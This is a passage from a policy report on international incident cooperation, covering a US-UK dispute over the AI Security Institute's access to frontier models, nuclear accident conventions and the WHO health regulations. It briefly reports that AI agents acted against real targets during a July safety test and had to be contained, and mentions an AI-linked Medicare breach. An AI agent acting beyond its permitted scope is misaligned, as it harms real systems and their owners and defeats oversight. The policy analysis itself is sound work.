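Securing American systems first is a reasonable aim. A government that gets a powerful hacking model early can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have anything similar, and each additional user adds some risk of a leak. AISI's record may also have counted against it, since agents running on Mythos 5 had acted against real targets during AISI's July test, though the American official did not mention this. But the aim does not explain why AISI could not test at the same time as the American agencies. Outsiders also could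 not tell how long a review would last. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and the right had written to demand its release.

### How Britain regained access

The Telegraph reported the change of policy on 11 October. The next day, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He said that ministers had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access". By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that access had been lost. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

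Narayan credited the reversal to two occasions. The first was a gathering of AI company leaders that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, which Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026) dates to 17 September, a week before Politico's report. Ministers were therefore probably trying to recover access while the government was telling the public that cooperation continued as usual. The second was the round of talks at the United Nations. The Press Association, in LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, also attributes the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. None of these accounts mentions a complaint under the memorandum, a meeting of the two institutes or any other agreed procedure.

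The White House had asked the companies to wait for an American review, so the change may simply mean that the agencies had finished reviewing the September models by mid-October. NDTV Profit, however, describes it as the reversal of a rule that required White House approval, which would be more than the end of one review, though both explanations could be true.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interval is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and even that may be too short, because the government did not say that AISI had received that model. The only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, and Politico had not listed Google among the companies asked to hold back. The hold may have prevented fewer tests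 than these dates suggest, because AISI had paused most of its own testing after the July incident and did not resume until 1 October.

### Whether the hold broke an agreement

No published text shows a breach. The closest thing to a relevant promise is a one-sentence description of the 2024 memorandum on the AI Security Institute's website, which says the two institutes agreed to "share model access". CAISI probably had Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had given it to comparable American organisations. If the memorandum commits each institute to sharing its access with the other, CAISI may not have met that commitment. But sharing under the memorandum is subject to contracts, and Anthropic's terms with CAISI could well have barred it from sharing the model.

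The White House was also not a party to the memorandum, which set out how the two institutes meant to work together. The request came from the White House cyber office, and CAISI, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, could not overrule the president's staff. A treaty would have bound the cyber office too, since international law holds a state responsible for the conduct of all its organs. The United States would probably have insisted on a national security exception, though, and a British government relying on the treaty would have had to contest whether the exception applied.

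Britain had no legal remedy against the companies either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI could not be given the power to compel access without legislation. Even a law that made testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he was writing about AI regulation in general and did not say the government would act if AISI lost access.

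The White House, by contrast, had legal powers it could use. Its request was apparently not an order, but both companies had seen the June export restrictions and had reason to expect more if they refused.

### Recovery or failure

Some features of the episode support the view that cooperation survived and recovered because it was informal. Britain did not have to accuse its closest ally of breaking the law, and Washington could change course without admitting fault. AISI and Anthropic kept talking throughout. A formal dispute before an international tribunal would almost certainly have lasted longer than 40 days, and might have made both sides less willing to compromise.

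Britain had means of persuasion that other members of the Network could not count on. Narayan had recently joined the cabinet, the prime minister was meeting Trump in person, and the King had invited the companies' chief executives to Scotland. The result is also not guaranteed to last. Asked how long it would, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He based his confidence on his conversations and cited no written undertaking.

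The timing supports a harsher view. Five weeks after AISI stopped its July test, Anthropic launched the successor to Mythos 5, and AISI could not check whether the new model behaved the same way. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach reached Australia on 10 September, during the same period. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports the request alongside White House concern about such breaches. If that concern prompted the hold, the same incidents gave other governments a reason to want access and the American government a reason to delay it.

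The harsher view fits the needs of an incident better. Containing the agents in AISI's July test took hours. An arrangement that takes weeks of ministerial lobbying to repair is too slow for such an emergency, even if it suits routine testing. The need for speed is a reason to settle the order of access beforehand, so that nobody has to negotiate it while a model is causing harm. It isn't by itself a reason for a treaty, because a tribunal would have been slower still.

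### What the dispute implies for an incident

The White House put securing its own systems ahead of early testing by its closest partner. It would have the same incentive in an incident that affected several countries, and a stronger one if the same flaw exposed American networks. Another affected country might then have to wait until American agencies had finished their repairs to get the model or details of the flaws it exploited.

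The dispute is weaker evidence about warnings than about access to models. OpenAI notified Australia while the hold was reportedly in force, and nothing suggests that the White House tried to prevent it. Telling a government what happened is much less sensitive than giving it a model that can find new ways into computer systems. An incident with identifiable victims would also put pressure on Washington that a disagreement over testing schedules did not.

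At a Commons hearing the day after Narayan's speech, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to act on a credible warning from AISI or the British intelligence services that a model was dangerous. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could halt training or deployment of a model it controlled, and Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model. Both cautioned that they could not always shut down models running on other companies' infrastructure. The promises are helpful, but AISI can produce the evidence for such a warning only about models it can examine or conduct that someone has already observed.

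Britain has started looking for ways to depend less on American decisions. Narayan said in his speech that he would not accept a future in which Britain relied on technologies it could not "understand or control", and The Tribune reports that he promised support for British AI and computer hardware. The minister in the June Lords debate put the planned investment at £1.6 billion. This effort will take years and, even if it succeeds, would not give investigators access to an American model involved in an incident. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI build up work that does not require privileged access, such as Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, and no government can cut off their access to it by asking a company to withhold it.

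Other institutes have fewer alternatives. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries at the end of November. This could greatly help smaller members of the Network, particularly those without the staff to run demanding tests. But to test unreleased American models, they would rely on Britain's access, which still depends on the companies' consent and on the White House choosing not to block it.

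## Nuclear accidents: notification is binding, assistance is not

Since 1986, governments have had one treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents and another on helping each other afterwards. A country that has an accident must warn the states it may affect, but no state has to send help.

### Chernobyl and the two conventions

A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and staff worked out that the contamination had come from outside the plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening.

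Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions at a special session. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduce the texts. The IAEA had already been developing guidelines for emergency assistance, which probably helped the negotiators finish quickly. Three states consented to the notification convention on the day of its adoption, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and it entered into force a month later. The assistance convention entered into force in February 1987. It now has more than 110 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* lists Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan as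 joining in 2025.

### The duty to notify

The notification convention applies to accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers reactors, fuel and waste plants, transport, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and spacecraft. The state must give notice even if a private company runs the facility. A similar rule for AI would have made the American government responsible for warning Australia about the Medicare breach, but the government would first have needed a way to learn of the breach from OpenAI.

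The state must notify "forthwith" the IAEA and every country that is or may be physically affected. The first message gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. More detail must follow promptly, including the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, weather conditions, monitoring results and any measures to protect the public. The state has to provide only the data "then available" to it and must send updates as the emergency develops, so it cannot delay notification because its investigation is unfinished. A rule like this would have weakened OpenAI's explanation for its delay in telling Australia.

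Every party must also name a contact point that is available continuously, and the IAEA keeps the list.

The wording leaves the state where the accident happened a lot of discretion. The convention does not set a radiation level above which a release counts as significant or say how many hours "forthwith" allows, so that state makes the first judgement on both. If another state disagrees, the two must consult, and after a year either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. However, a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins, and the convention has no penalties.

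### What Japan reported from Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Most of the entries below come from the IAEA's timeline of its own response (IAEA, 2011), converted to Japanese time. The time of the emergency declaration comes from the Japan Medical Association.

| 11 March 2011 | Event |
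|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes off Japan's east coast |
| 15:42 | The plant's operator, TEPCO, reports the loss of power to Japanese officials; in Vienna, the IAEA's seismic centre warns colleagues of possible damage at four plants |
| 16:21 | The IAEA reaches Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 16:48 | The IAEA offers assistance |
| 17:06 | The IAEA alerts its member states |
| 17:45 | Japan's first formal message arrives, naming only the Onagawa plant |
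| 18:45 | Japan's second message also names Fukushima Daiichi |
| 19:03 | The Japanese government declares a nuclear emergency |

Three hours passed between TEPCO's report to the authorities and the message that named the plant to the IAEA. That was slow for a duty to notify "forthwith", but far quicker than the Soviet Union's notification in 1986, and Japan was dealing with one of the largest natural disasters in its history. The IAEA's own seismic monitoring prompted the first call, and the agency had alerted other countries before Japan's first formal message arrived.

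Japan provided information about the accident under Article 3 of the convention, which says that states "may notify" others of accidents outside the main definition, rather than under the binding duty. The IAEA does not explain this choice. Japan may have judged that the release posed no significant danger to other countries, but nobody could have been sure of that in the first days. The choice made little visible difference to the flow of information. By early June the IAEA's restricted website for emergency contacts held more than 950 messages from Japan.

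The practical arrangements caused more trouble than the legal ones. Japan gave parts of the response to the health ministry and the prime minister's office, neither of which was an official contact point, so the IAEA at first had to reach them through Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna. Much of the early information came in press releases in Japanese, and the IAEA arranged unofficial translations to save time. Many countries did not acknowledge the IAEA's first alert, and staff had to telephone them.

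Neighbouring governments complained most about a deliberate release. From 4 to 10 April TEPCO discharged 10,393 tons of radioactive water into the Pacific, some of it about 100 times over the legal limit. South Korea and China criticised Japan for giving no advance warning (Maclean's, *Fukushima Daiichi water only lightly contaminated*). Japan's foreign minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, replied that the government had briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo hours before the discharge began and had broken no international law (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan defends radioactive water disposal, vows to fully inform world*, 2011). Both sides could be right, because the convention obliges a state to pass on information and to respond to requests for consultation "as far as is reasonably practicable", but not to consult its neighbours before it acts.

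Afterwards the IAEA changed its procedures but not the 1986 texts. In June 2011 it replaced the restricted website with the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, and a year later it issued a new manual for emergency communication. Its members also unanimously adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, under which the IAEA held meetings on emergency response. It already ran regular exercises. The simpler ones test whether national contact points answer in time and fill in forms correctly, and the largest rehearse the first phase of a severe accident.

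### The ruthenium-106 release of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations in several European countries detected small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from reprocessing used nuclear fuel and is also used in cancer treatment. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA collected measurements from its members and circulated them on 13 October through the system it had introduced after Fukushima, according to Nuclear Engineering International. German radiation experts calculated that the release probably came from the southern Urals in Russia.

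On 20 November Russia's weather service said that a station near Mayak, a reprocessing plant in that region, had recorded ruthenium at 986 times the usual level. The next day Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities, as *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reports. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, argued in *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* that stations in Slovakia and Romania, about 3,000 kilometres from Mayak, had also recorded very high concentrations. It added that the dose anyone could have received was one 20,000th of the annual limit. Russian officials later suggested that the material came from a satellite that burned up in the atmosphere.

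In January 2018 a Russian institute invited foreign experts to join an international commission on the ruthenium release. The commission reached no joint conclusion, and by July Russia had not answered technical questions from four of the commission's European members, according to ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators. A later study found that Mayak was the most likely source (World Nuclear News, *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*), but Russia has never reported an accident there.

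Even if the material came from Mayak, Russia may not have broken the convention. The amounts that reached other countries were very small, so Russia could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad and that the duty to notify never applied. No government is known to have used the convention's dispute procedure to test this. The IAEA could ask for data, but neither convention lets it investigate a site without the state's consent. Some have proposed an AI agency on the same model, which would have the same weakness.

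Other countries at least knew that something had happened, because radioactive material crosses borders and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Sweden discovered Chernobyl the same way. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer leaves traces mainly in the logs of the developer and the victim, so if a government or company failed to report the intrusion, outsiders would be much less likely to find out.

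### Assistance on request

Under the assistance convention, a state can ask any other party for help whether or not the accident began on its own territory. A state that receives a request must "promptly decide" whether it can help and on what terms, and tell the requesting state. It can refuse without giving a reason. Parties must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available "within the limits of their capabilities", but this does not commit them to sending any.

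The convention is more exact about what happens once a state agrees to help. Unless the two sides agree otherwise:

- The requesting state directs the work on its territory.
- It cannot sue the helpers for damage they cause, and it takes over claims that others bring against them, except in cases of wilful misconduct.
- It compensates the helpers for injuries to their staff and for lost or damaged equipment.

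A state that requests help must protect the helpers from arrest and prosecution for acts in the course of their duties. States can opt out of the rules on immunity and claims, and Algeria has opted out of both, according to the IAEA's list of declarations, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

The helper decides whether to charge. If it does, the requesting state pays its costs, even if the accident happened in another country. A helper considering free assistance must take into account where the accident began and the needs of developing countries, but the convention gives the requesting state no claim against the state where the accident began. If these rules had applied to the Medicare breach, Britain could have sent specialists to Australia and billed the Australian government, and the United States would have owed nothing.

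Japan did not invoke the assistance convention in 2011 but still received help. The IAEA lists 22 governments and the European Commission among those that offered help. On 12 March the IAEA asked the members of its Response and Assistance Network, a register of national experts and equipment, what they could provide. Japan asked for experts in radiation monitoring and health effects on 15 March, four days after the IAEA's first offer. The next day the IAEA passed on a Japanese request to the United States and France for robots and remotely controlled vehicles that could work in high radiation. Four monitoring teams worked in Japan between 18 March and 18 April. Specialists in food safety, reactors and marine monitoring also went.

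Japan received many offers of help, so a duty to provide it would probably have changed little. The delay came before Japan asked, while its government was working out what it needed. But Japan is rich and has many allies, and a poorer state could not count on the same response.

### Why states bound themselves only to inform

The same governments adopted both conventions at the same session after the same accident, so the difference between them must come from what a state would have to do under each. Giving a warning is easy because the government already has the facts or can get them from the operator, and the main drawback is embarrassment. Helping can mean sending scarce specialists into danger when they may be needed at home, and nobody can estimate the expense in advance.

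Every country can benefit from a warning of a nuclear accident, including those without reactors, and any country with a reactor may one day have to give one. Only a few states have the experts and equipment to help after a serious accident, so a duty to help would have fallen mostly on them. They had little reason to accept that duty when they could decide case by case whether to help.

The vague trigger also made the duty to inform easier to accept. A government worried about secrecy could sign knowing that it would be the first to judge whether a release mattered to other states. A stricter text, with a radiation threshold and a deadline in hours, might have covered the 2017 release, but fewer states might have joined.

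### Compensation by formula

Governments later accepted a limited binding duty to pay for nuclear accidents in other countries. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025) was adopted in 1997 and entered into force in April 2015. It requires the state where the nuclear installation is located to ensure that 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs) are available. An SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and is worth slightly more than a pound. If the damage exceeds that sum, the other parties contribute too.

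Each state's contribution to this second layer has two parts. The first is 300 SDRs for every megawatt of thermal power its reactors are authorised to produce. The second is a share of an additional sum, equal to a tenth of all the states' first parts combined, which is divided according to their rates of contribution to the United Nations budget.

Suppose the parties' reactors have a combined thermal power of 400,000 megawatts. The first part comes to 120 million SDRs and the second to 12 million. A country with 10,000 megawatts and 5% of the parties' combined UN rates would owe 3 million SDRs plus 600,000, or 3.6 million in all. A cap, which mainly protects countries with very many reactors, limits every state except the one with the installation to a share of the total equal to its UN percentage plus eight percentage points. The cap rises slightly once the parties' reactors reach 625,000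 megawatts.

Half of the second layer covers damage anywhere in the parties' territory, and the other half covers only damage outside the state with the installation. This prevents victims in that state, who are likely to be the most numerous, from using up all the money. The state whose courts handle the claims, normally the one where the accident happened, asks the other parties for money when it needs it, rather than drawing on a standing fund.

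The British science and nuclear minister, Vallance (2025), told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that there had been "no calls on this fund". So nobody knows whether parliaments would release the money promptly. He put the second layer at about £120 million with Britain as a member, and the British share at £6.6 million. That total is small compared with the damage from a major accident, since compensation for Fukushima has run to trillions of yen.

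States had commercial as well as humanitarian reasons to join the convention. Under it, only the operator of an installation is liable, whether or not it was at fault, and normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims. Japan and the United States had no such treaty between them at the time of the Fukushima accident, so people sued TEPCO and the reactor supplier in American courts. The British government told a parliamentary committee that the cases failed but took almost ten years, and that investors and suppliers were reluctant to take part in nuclear projects without the convention's protection. Japan accepted the convention in 2015, which brought it into force. Contributing states therefore gain protection for their own industries in return, and they can calculate the most they would have to pay.

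The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has only 12 parties, and most western European states rely on an older regional system. In January 2026 the parties agreed to exempt every state without reactors from contributing to the second layer of compensation. Among current members this affects only Benin and Montenegro, and it would shrink that layer by only about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). The exemption would remove one reason for other states to stay out, but it takes effect only when all 12 parties have ratified it.

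## Disease outbreaks: binding rules without enforcement

The International Health Regulations give governments a deadline for reporting dangerous outbreaks, something the nuclear notification convention lacks. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, adopted the current version in 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. The regulations bound every WHO member that did not reject them within 18 months, with no need for ratification, which helps explain why 196 states are parties.

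*Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes a trade-off central to the regulations. States report outbreaks early, and in return other states limit the damage to the reporting states' travel and trade. Governments have repeatedly failed to limit this damage, and China's conduct in the first weeks of COVID-19 raises doubts about whether states will report early. The regulations contain no penalty for failing to do either.

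### What states must report, and when

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), each state assesses events on its territory with a "decision instrument" set out in an annex. Smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza automatically count as potential international emergencies. For anything else, the instrument has four tests, which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of a review that WHO's members had requested, lists as follows:

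- The event has a serious impact on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- It carries a significant risk of international spread.
- It carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of any event that meets two of four criteria, even if the cause is unknown. The last criterion, a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions, is awkward because that risk is also a government's main reason not to report.

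Several deadlines follow from the regulations:

| Duty | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to assess urgent events nationally | 48 hours | A report of the event |
| Notify WHO of a potential international emergency | 24 hours | The state's own assessment |
| Acknowledge a WHO request for verification and send the available information | 24 hours | WHO's request |
| Tell WHO about infected people or contaminated goods that have crossed a border | 24 hours, "as far as practicable" | Evidence of the risk |
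| Tell WHO about extra measures that significantly disrupt travel or trade | 48 hours | The start of the measure |

The 24-hour limit on notification has a gap, because the state decides when its assessment is complete. Each state must build the capacity to assess an outbreak within 48 hours, but this requirement does not limit how long officials may spend on a particular one. In Britain, the focal point is the office that WHO can reach at any hour. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, it notifies WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, after the health department has signed off. If laboratory results are still pending, it may discuss a strong suspicion with WHO but does not have to.

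WHO can also learn of an outbreak from the press, other governments or its own monitoring, and ask the affected state to verify the report. If the state declines an offer to assess the outbreak together, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk is serious enough. It cannot send a team without the state's consent. It must also keep most of the information in a state's notification confidential from other governments until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that control measures are likely to fail. This confidentiality should make governments more willing to report, but it can also delay warnings to everyone else.

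WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest alarm available in 2005. A committee of experts advises the director-general, who can declare an emergency even if the affected state objects.

### China's first reports

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the press coverage and wrote to WHO, a monitoring system picked up a machine translation of the article, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the commission.

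None of these was a notification from the Chinese government to WHO. *The adoption of international travel measures* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) says in passing that China's disease control centre did notify WHO on 31 December. The panel's account is probably more reliable, because the panel reconstructed the sequence from WHO's internal documents and correspondence.

WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed WHO on 44 cases the same day. They met the 24-hour deadline if it ran from the formal request, but took two days if it ran from the first request. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

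Later information came more slowly. A laboratory in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. On 15 January WHO and China agreed on a visit to Wuhan, and the team arrived on 20 January. On that day Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people. Thailand and Japan had already found cases.

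It is hard to say whether China broke the regulations. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia was clearly unusual, and its resemblance to SARS, which had spread from China in 2002 and 2003, made it hard to treat as minor. By that reasoning, a notification was due around the turn of the year. But the 24-hour deadline started only when China completed its own assessment, and outsiders do not know when that was. The regulations set up no body to rule on whether China had complied, and the panel stated that it did not intend to assign blame.

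The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response was more critical of the rules. It judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the director-general declared one, and called the regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action. Its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), added that some duties to share information were too vague and that details of cases had arrived too slowly. A separate committee that reviewed the regulations for WHO rejected part of this criticism. Its report, *Functioning of the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found much of the text "well considered, appropriate, and meaningful". Even so, the chronology supports the panel on speed. Public sources alerted WHO within a day of the Wuhan notices, but governments waited another five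 days for a formal alert.

However, an earlier alarm might not have changed much. When WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, yet most governments took no forceful action at home until March. The panel called February 2020 a "lost month" and concluded that governments had thought waiting had fewer drawbacks than acting. The regulations require states to have the capacity to respond to an outbreak, but they leave each state to decide how forcefully to use it.

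### Travel restrictions during Ebola and COVID-19

Governments were quicker to act at their borders. During an emergency, WHO issues recommendations on travel and trade, which the regulations define as non-binding. Article 43, which is binding, lets a state go further than WHO recommends, but only if no reasonably available alternative would give the same protection with less disruption. The state must base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence, and review the measure within three months. A government can therefore ignore WHO's advice without necessarily breaking the law.

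WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014 and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, made what they believed was the first study of whether states followed WHO travel advice. They searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, wrote to embassies where the information was unclear, and obtained usable data for 187 of the 196 parties.

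In the survey, 58 states, or 31%, had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. Of these, 43, including Australia and Canada, refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission. The other 15 imposed lesser restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. Entry bans were most common in the Americas (43% of countries) and Africa (38%), while only one European country had one. The count is limited because a third of the data came from sources other than official websites and the survey covered only one month. Some of the measures had little medical value. A certificate did not prove that its holder was free of Ebola, because an infected traveller could test negative until the third day of symptoms.

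During COVID-19 almost every government ignored WHO's advice against travel restrictions. Grépin and colleagues compiled 11,431 travel measures from 2020, mostly from media reports. More than 60% of WHO's members had adopted at least one by 30 January, before the emergency declaration could have influenced them, and every member had done so by 18 March. Some of these measures were only screening, such as temperature checks, which hardly interferes with travel. But more than 68% of the members that had acted by 30 January, or at least two-fifths of all members, had already gone further. About 56% had closed their borders completely by the end of the year.

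WHO's own oversight committee counted 100 members that had gone beyond WHO's recommendations, according to Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic*. Grépin and colleagues' count was higher, but it included every measure, not only those that exceeded the advice. The committee's figure is still more than half of the membership, compared with the 31% of parties that exceeded the advice during Ebola.

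Not all of these restrictions were unlawful. Researchers now have evidence that some measures can work, notably quarantine combined with testing, if governments apply them early and to travellers from everywhere. A government that closed its border in February 2020 could argue that it had no equally protective alternative. The reporting rule leaves less room for argument, because a state must tell WHO within 48 hours about any measure that refuses entry or delays travellers for more than a day, unless WHO has recommended it. Grépin and colleagues found that many governments did not officially report their measures. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* concludes that states kept imposing travel bans without offering a public health justification.

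A country harmed by such a ban can do little beyond asking for consultations. WHO can ask the other government to reconsider, and arbitration is possible only if both states have accepted it. Rhymer and Speare quote WHO's list of the consequences of breaking the rules, which includes a "tarnished international image" and public outrage but no sanctions.

### Why a government might keep quiet

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and several of its neighbours, and the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions. The South African foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Other countries where the variant was already spreading had not yet found it and faced no such bans.

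The case shows how breaching one duty weakens the other. Suppose border closures would cost a country $10 billion, and its government sees a 60% chance that the outbreak will become known even if it stays silent. Reporting would cost the country $10 billion, while silence has an expected cost of $6 billion. The government gains by waiting unless early help is worth more than the $4 billion difference. This calculation leaves out the lives that an early warning would save abroad, which the government may not count.

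The regulations address both sides of this calculation. Article 43 should make reporting less damaging, and WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports makes outbreaks harder to conceal. The Wuhan chronology suggests that outside monitoring works better, since WHO heard about the outbreak within a day without being notified by the Chinese government. Article 43 offered much less protection. Around 30 January 2020, about 40% of WHO's members had travel measures specifically against China, and by 11 March, when WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, the share had passed 80%. The share with measures against Italy, Iran and South Korea rose from almost nothing to about 60% within three weeks.

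Grépin and colleagues note earlier research that linked WHO's pandemic announcement to new border restrictions, even after allowing for case numbers and media attention. A government that reports an outbreak may thus set off a declaration that leads other countries to impose border restrictions on it. The evidence for concealment is weaker than for restrictions, because researchers can count border closures but not the outbreaks that governments chose not to report. A state or company deciding whether to disclose an AI incident could also have to weigh disclosure against the risk of restrictions.

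### Paying for COVID-19 tools by formula

The regulations contain little about help or money. States undertake to collaborate "to the extent possible", including in raising funds, but no article specifies what each must contribute. When supplies ran short in 2020, many governments kept their own stocks. By April, 75 countries had imposed export controls on medical supplies and medicines, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response.

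The main international effort to share the cost was the ACT-Accelerator, a partnership of health agencies that supplied tests, treatments, vaccines and protective equipment to poorer countries. COVAX was its vaccine arm. The partnership began with voluntary pledges. *The Responsibility-Sharing of Nation-States and the ACT-Accelerator* compared these pledges with the roughly US$32.8 billion the partnership needed from governments after other donors' contributions. By 12 March 2021, states had pledged US$11.7 billion, or about 35%, and a few countries had made most of the pledges.

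In February 2022 the partnership adopted a sharing key. According to *Public health round-up*, a news column in WHO's journal, the key set a "fair share" for each richer country based on the size of its economy and what it would gain from a faster recovery of the world economy and trade. An earlier version used national income, income per head and the openness of the economy, so in principle a country that relied heavily on trade would pay more than an equally rich country that did not. The organisers sought US$16 billion in grants and US$6.8 billion to deliver the supplies within recipient countries.

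Few governments paid their full share under the key. Germany pledged US$1.22 billion in March 2022, according to *Public health round-up*, and Norway and Sweden later gave US$340 million and US$300 million. In July the same column listed all three as having exceeded their shares. The partnership had received US$5.6 billion for its 2021/22 budget and still lacked US$11.2 billion, so it had raised a third of the total. That is about the same proportion as in March 2021, before the key existed, although the two figures cover different periods and donors. The voluntary key made shortfalls easier to see but did little to reduce them. Its timing also hurt, because rich countries had already vaccinated most of their adults by early 2022 and had less reason to pay.

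The key also drew criticism because it counted only money, so a government could pay its share while making the vaccine shortage worse in other ways. *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* questions whether Germany had paid its fair share when it had bought up vaccines, declined to share doses early and blocked a temporary waiver of patent rules.

### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

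WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, and these took effect for most states in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to support implementation, which can advise and assist states but cannot punish them. Grépin and colleagues note that the amendments also strengthened the process for settling disputes over travel and trade restrictions. A Coordinating Financial Mechanism is to help countries find money for preparedness and response, but it does not oblige states to contribute.

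The amendments did not close the gap in the 24-hour rule. In the amended text published by the Council of the EU, the 24 hours still start when the state finishes its assessment. India, New Zealand and the United States had proposed that states complete the assessment within 48 hours of their focal point receiving the relevant information, and Russia and Malaysia proposed similar wording (WHO, 2023). With the 24 hours for notification, states would have had three days in total, counted from a fixed starting point.

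The United States had proposed the tighter deadline, but in July 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, formally rejected the whole package of amendments as a threat to American sovereignty. Under the regulations, a state that rejects an amendment in time is not bound by it. President Trump had also ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It is less clear whether the original 2005 text still binds the United States, because the regulations have provisions for new members and for non-members that want to join, but none for a member that leaves.

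### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It's a treaty, so unlike the regulations, it binds only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. States can't sign it until the members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, known as Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

The annex is meant to strengthen the weak incentive to report. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting products in return. The main agreement already outlines how products would be shared. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests, with at least 10% of production donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these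 according to need. Governments would thus settle the size of the contribution before an outbreak, which they failed to do for COVID-19.

This key depends on contracts between WHO and the companies, and those contracts are among the main points of dispute. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports disagreement in July 2026 over enforceable contracts for the companies and laboratories that use the material. Developed countries also want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would let researchers start work without waiting for paperwork. Developing countries object that WHO could not then tell which company had used their data, so they would be giving it up with no guarantee of vaccines.

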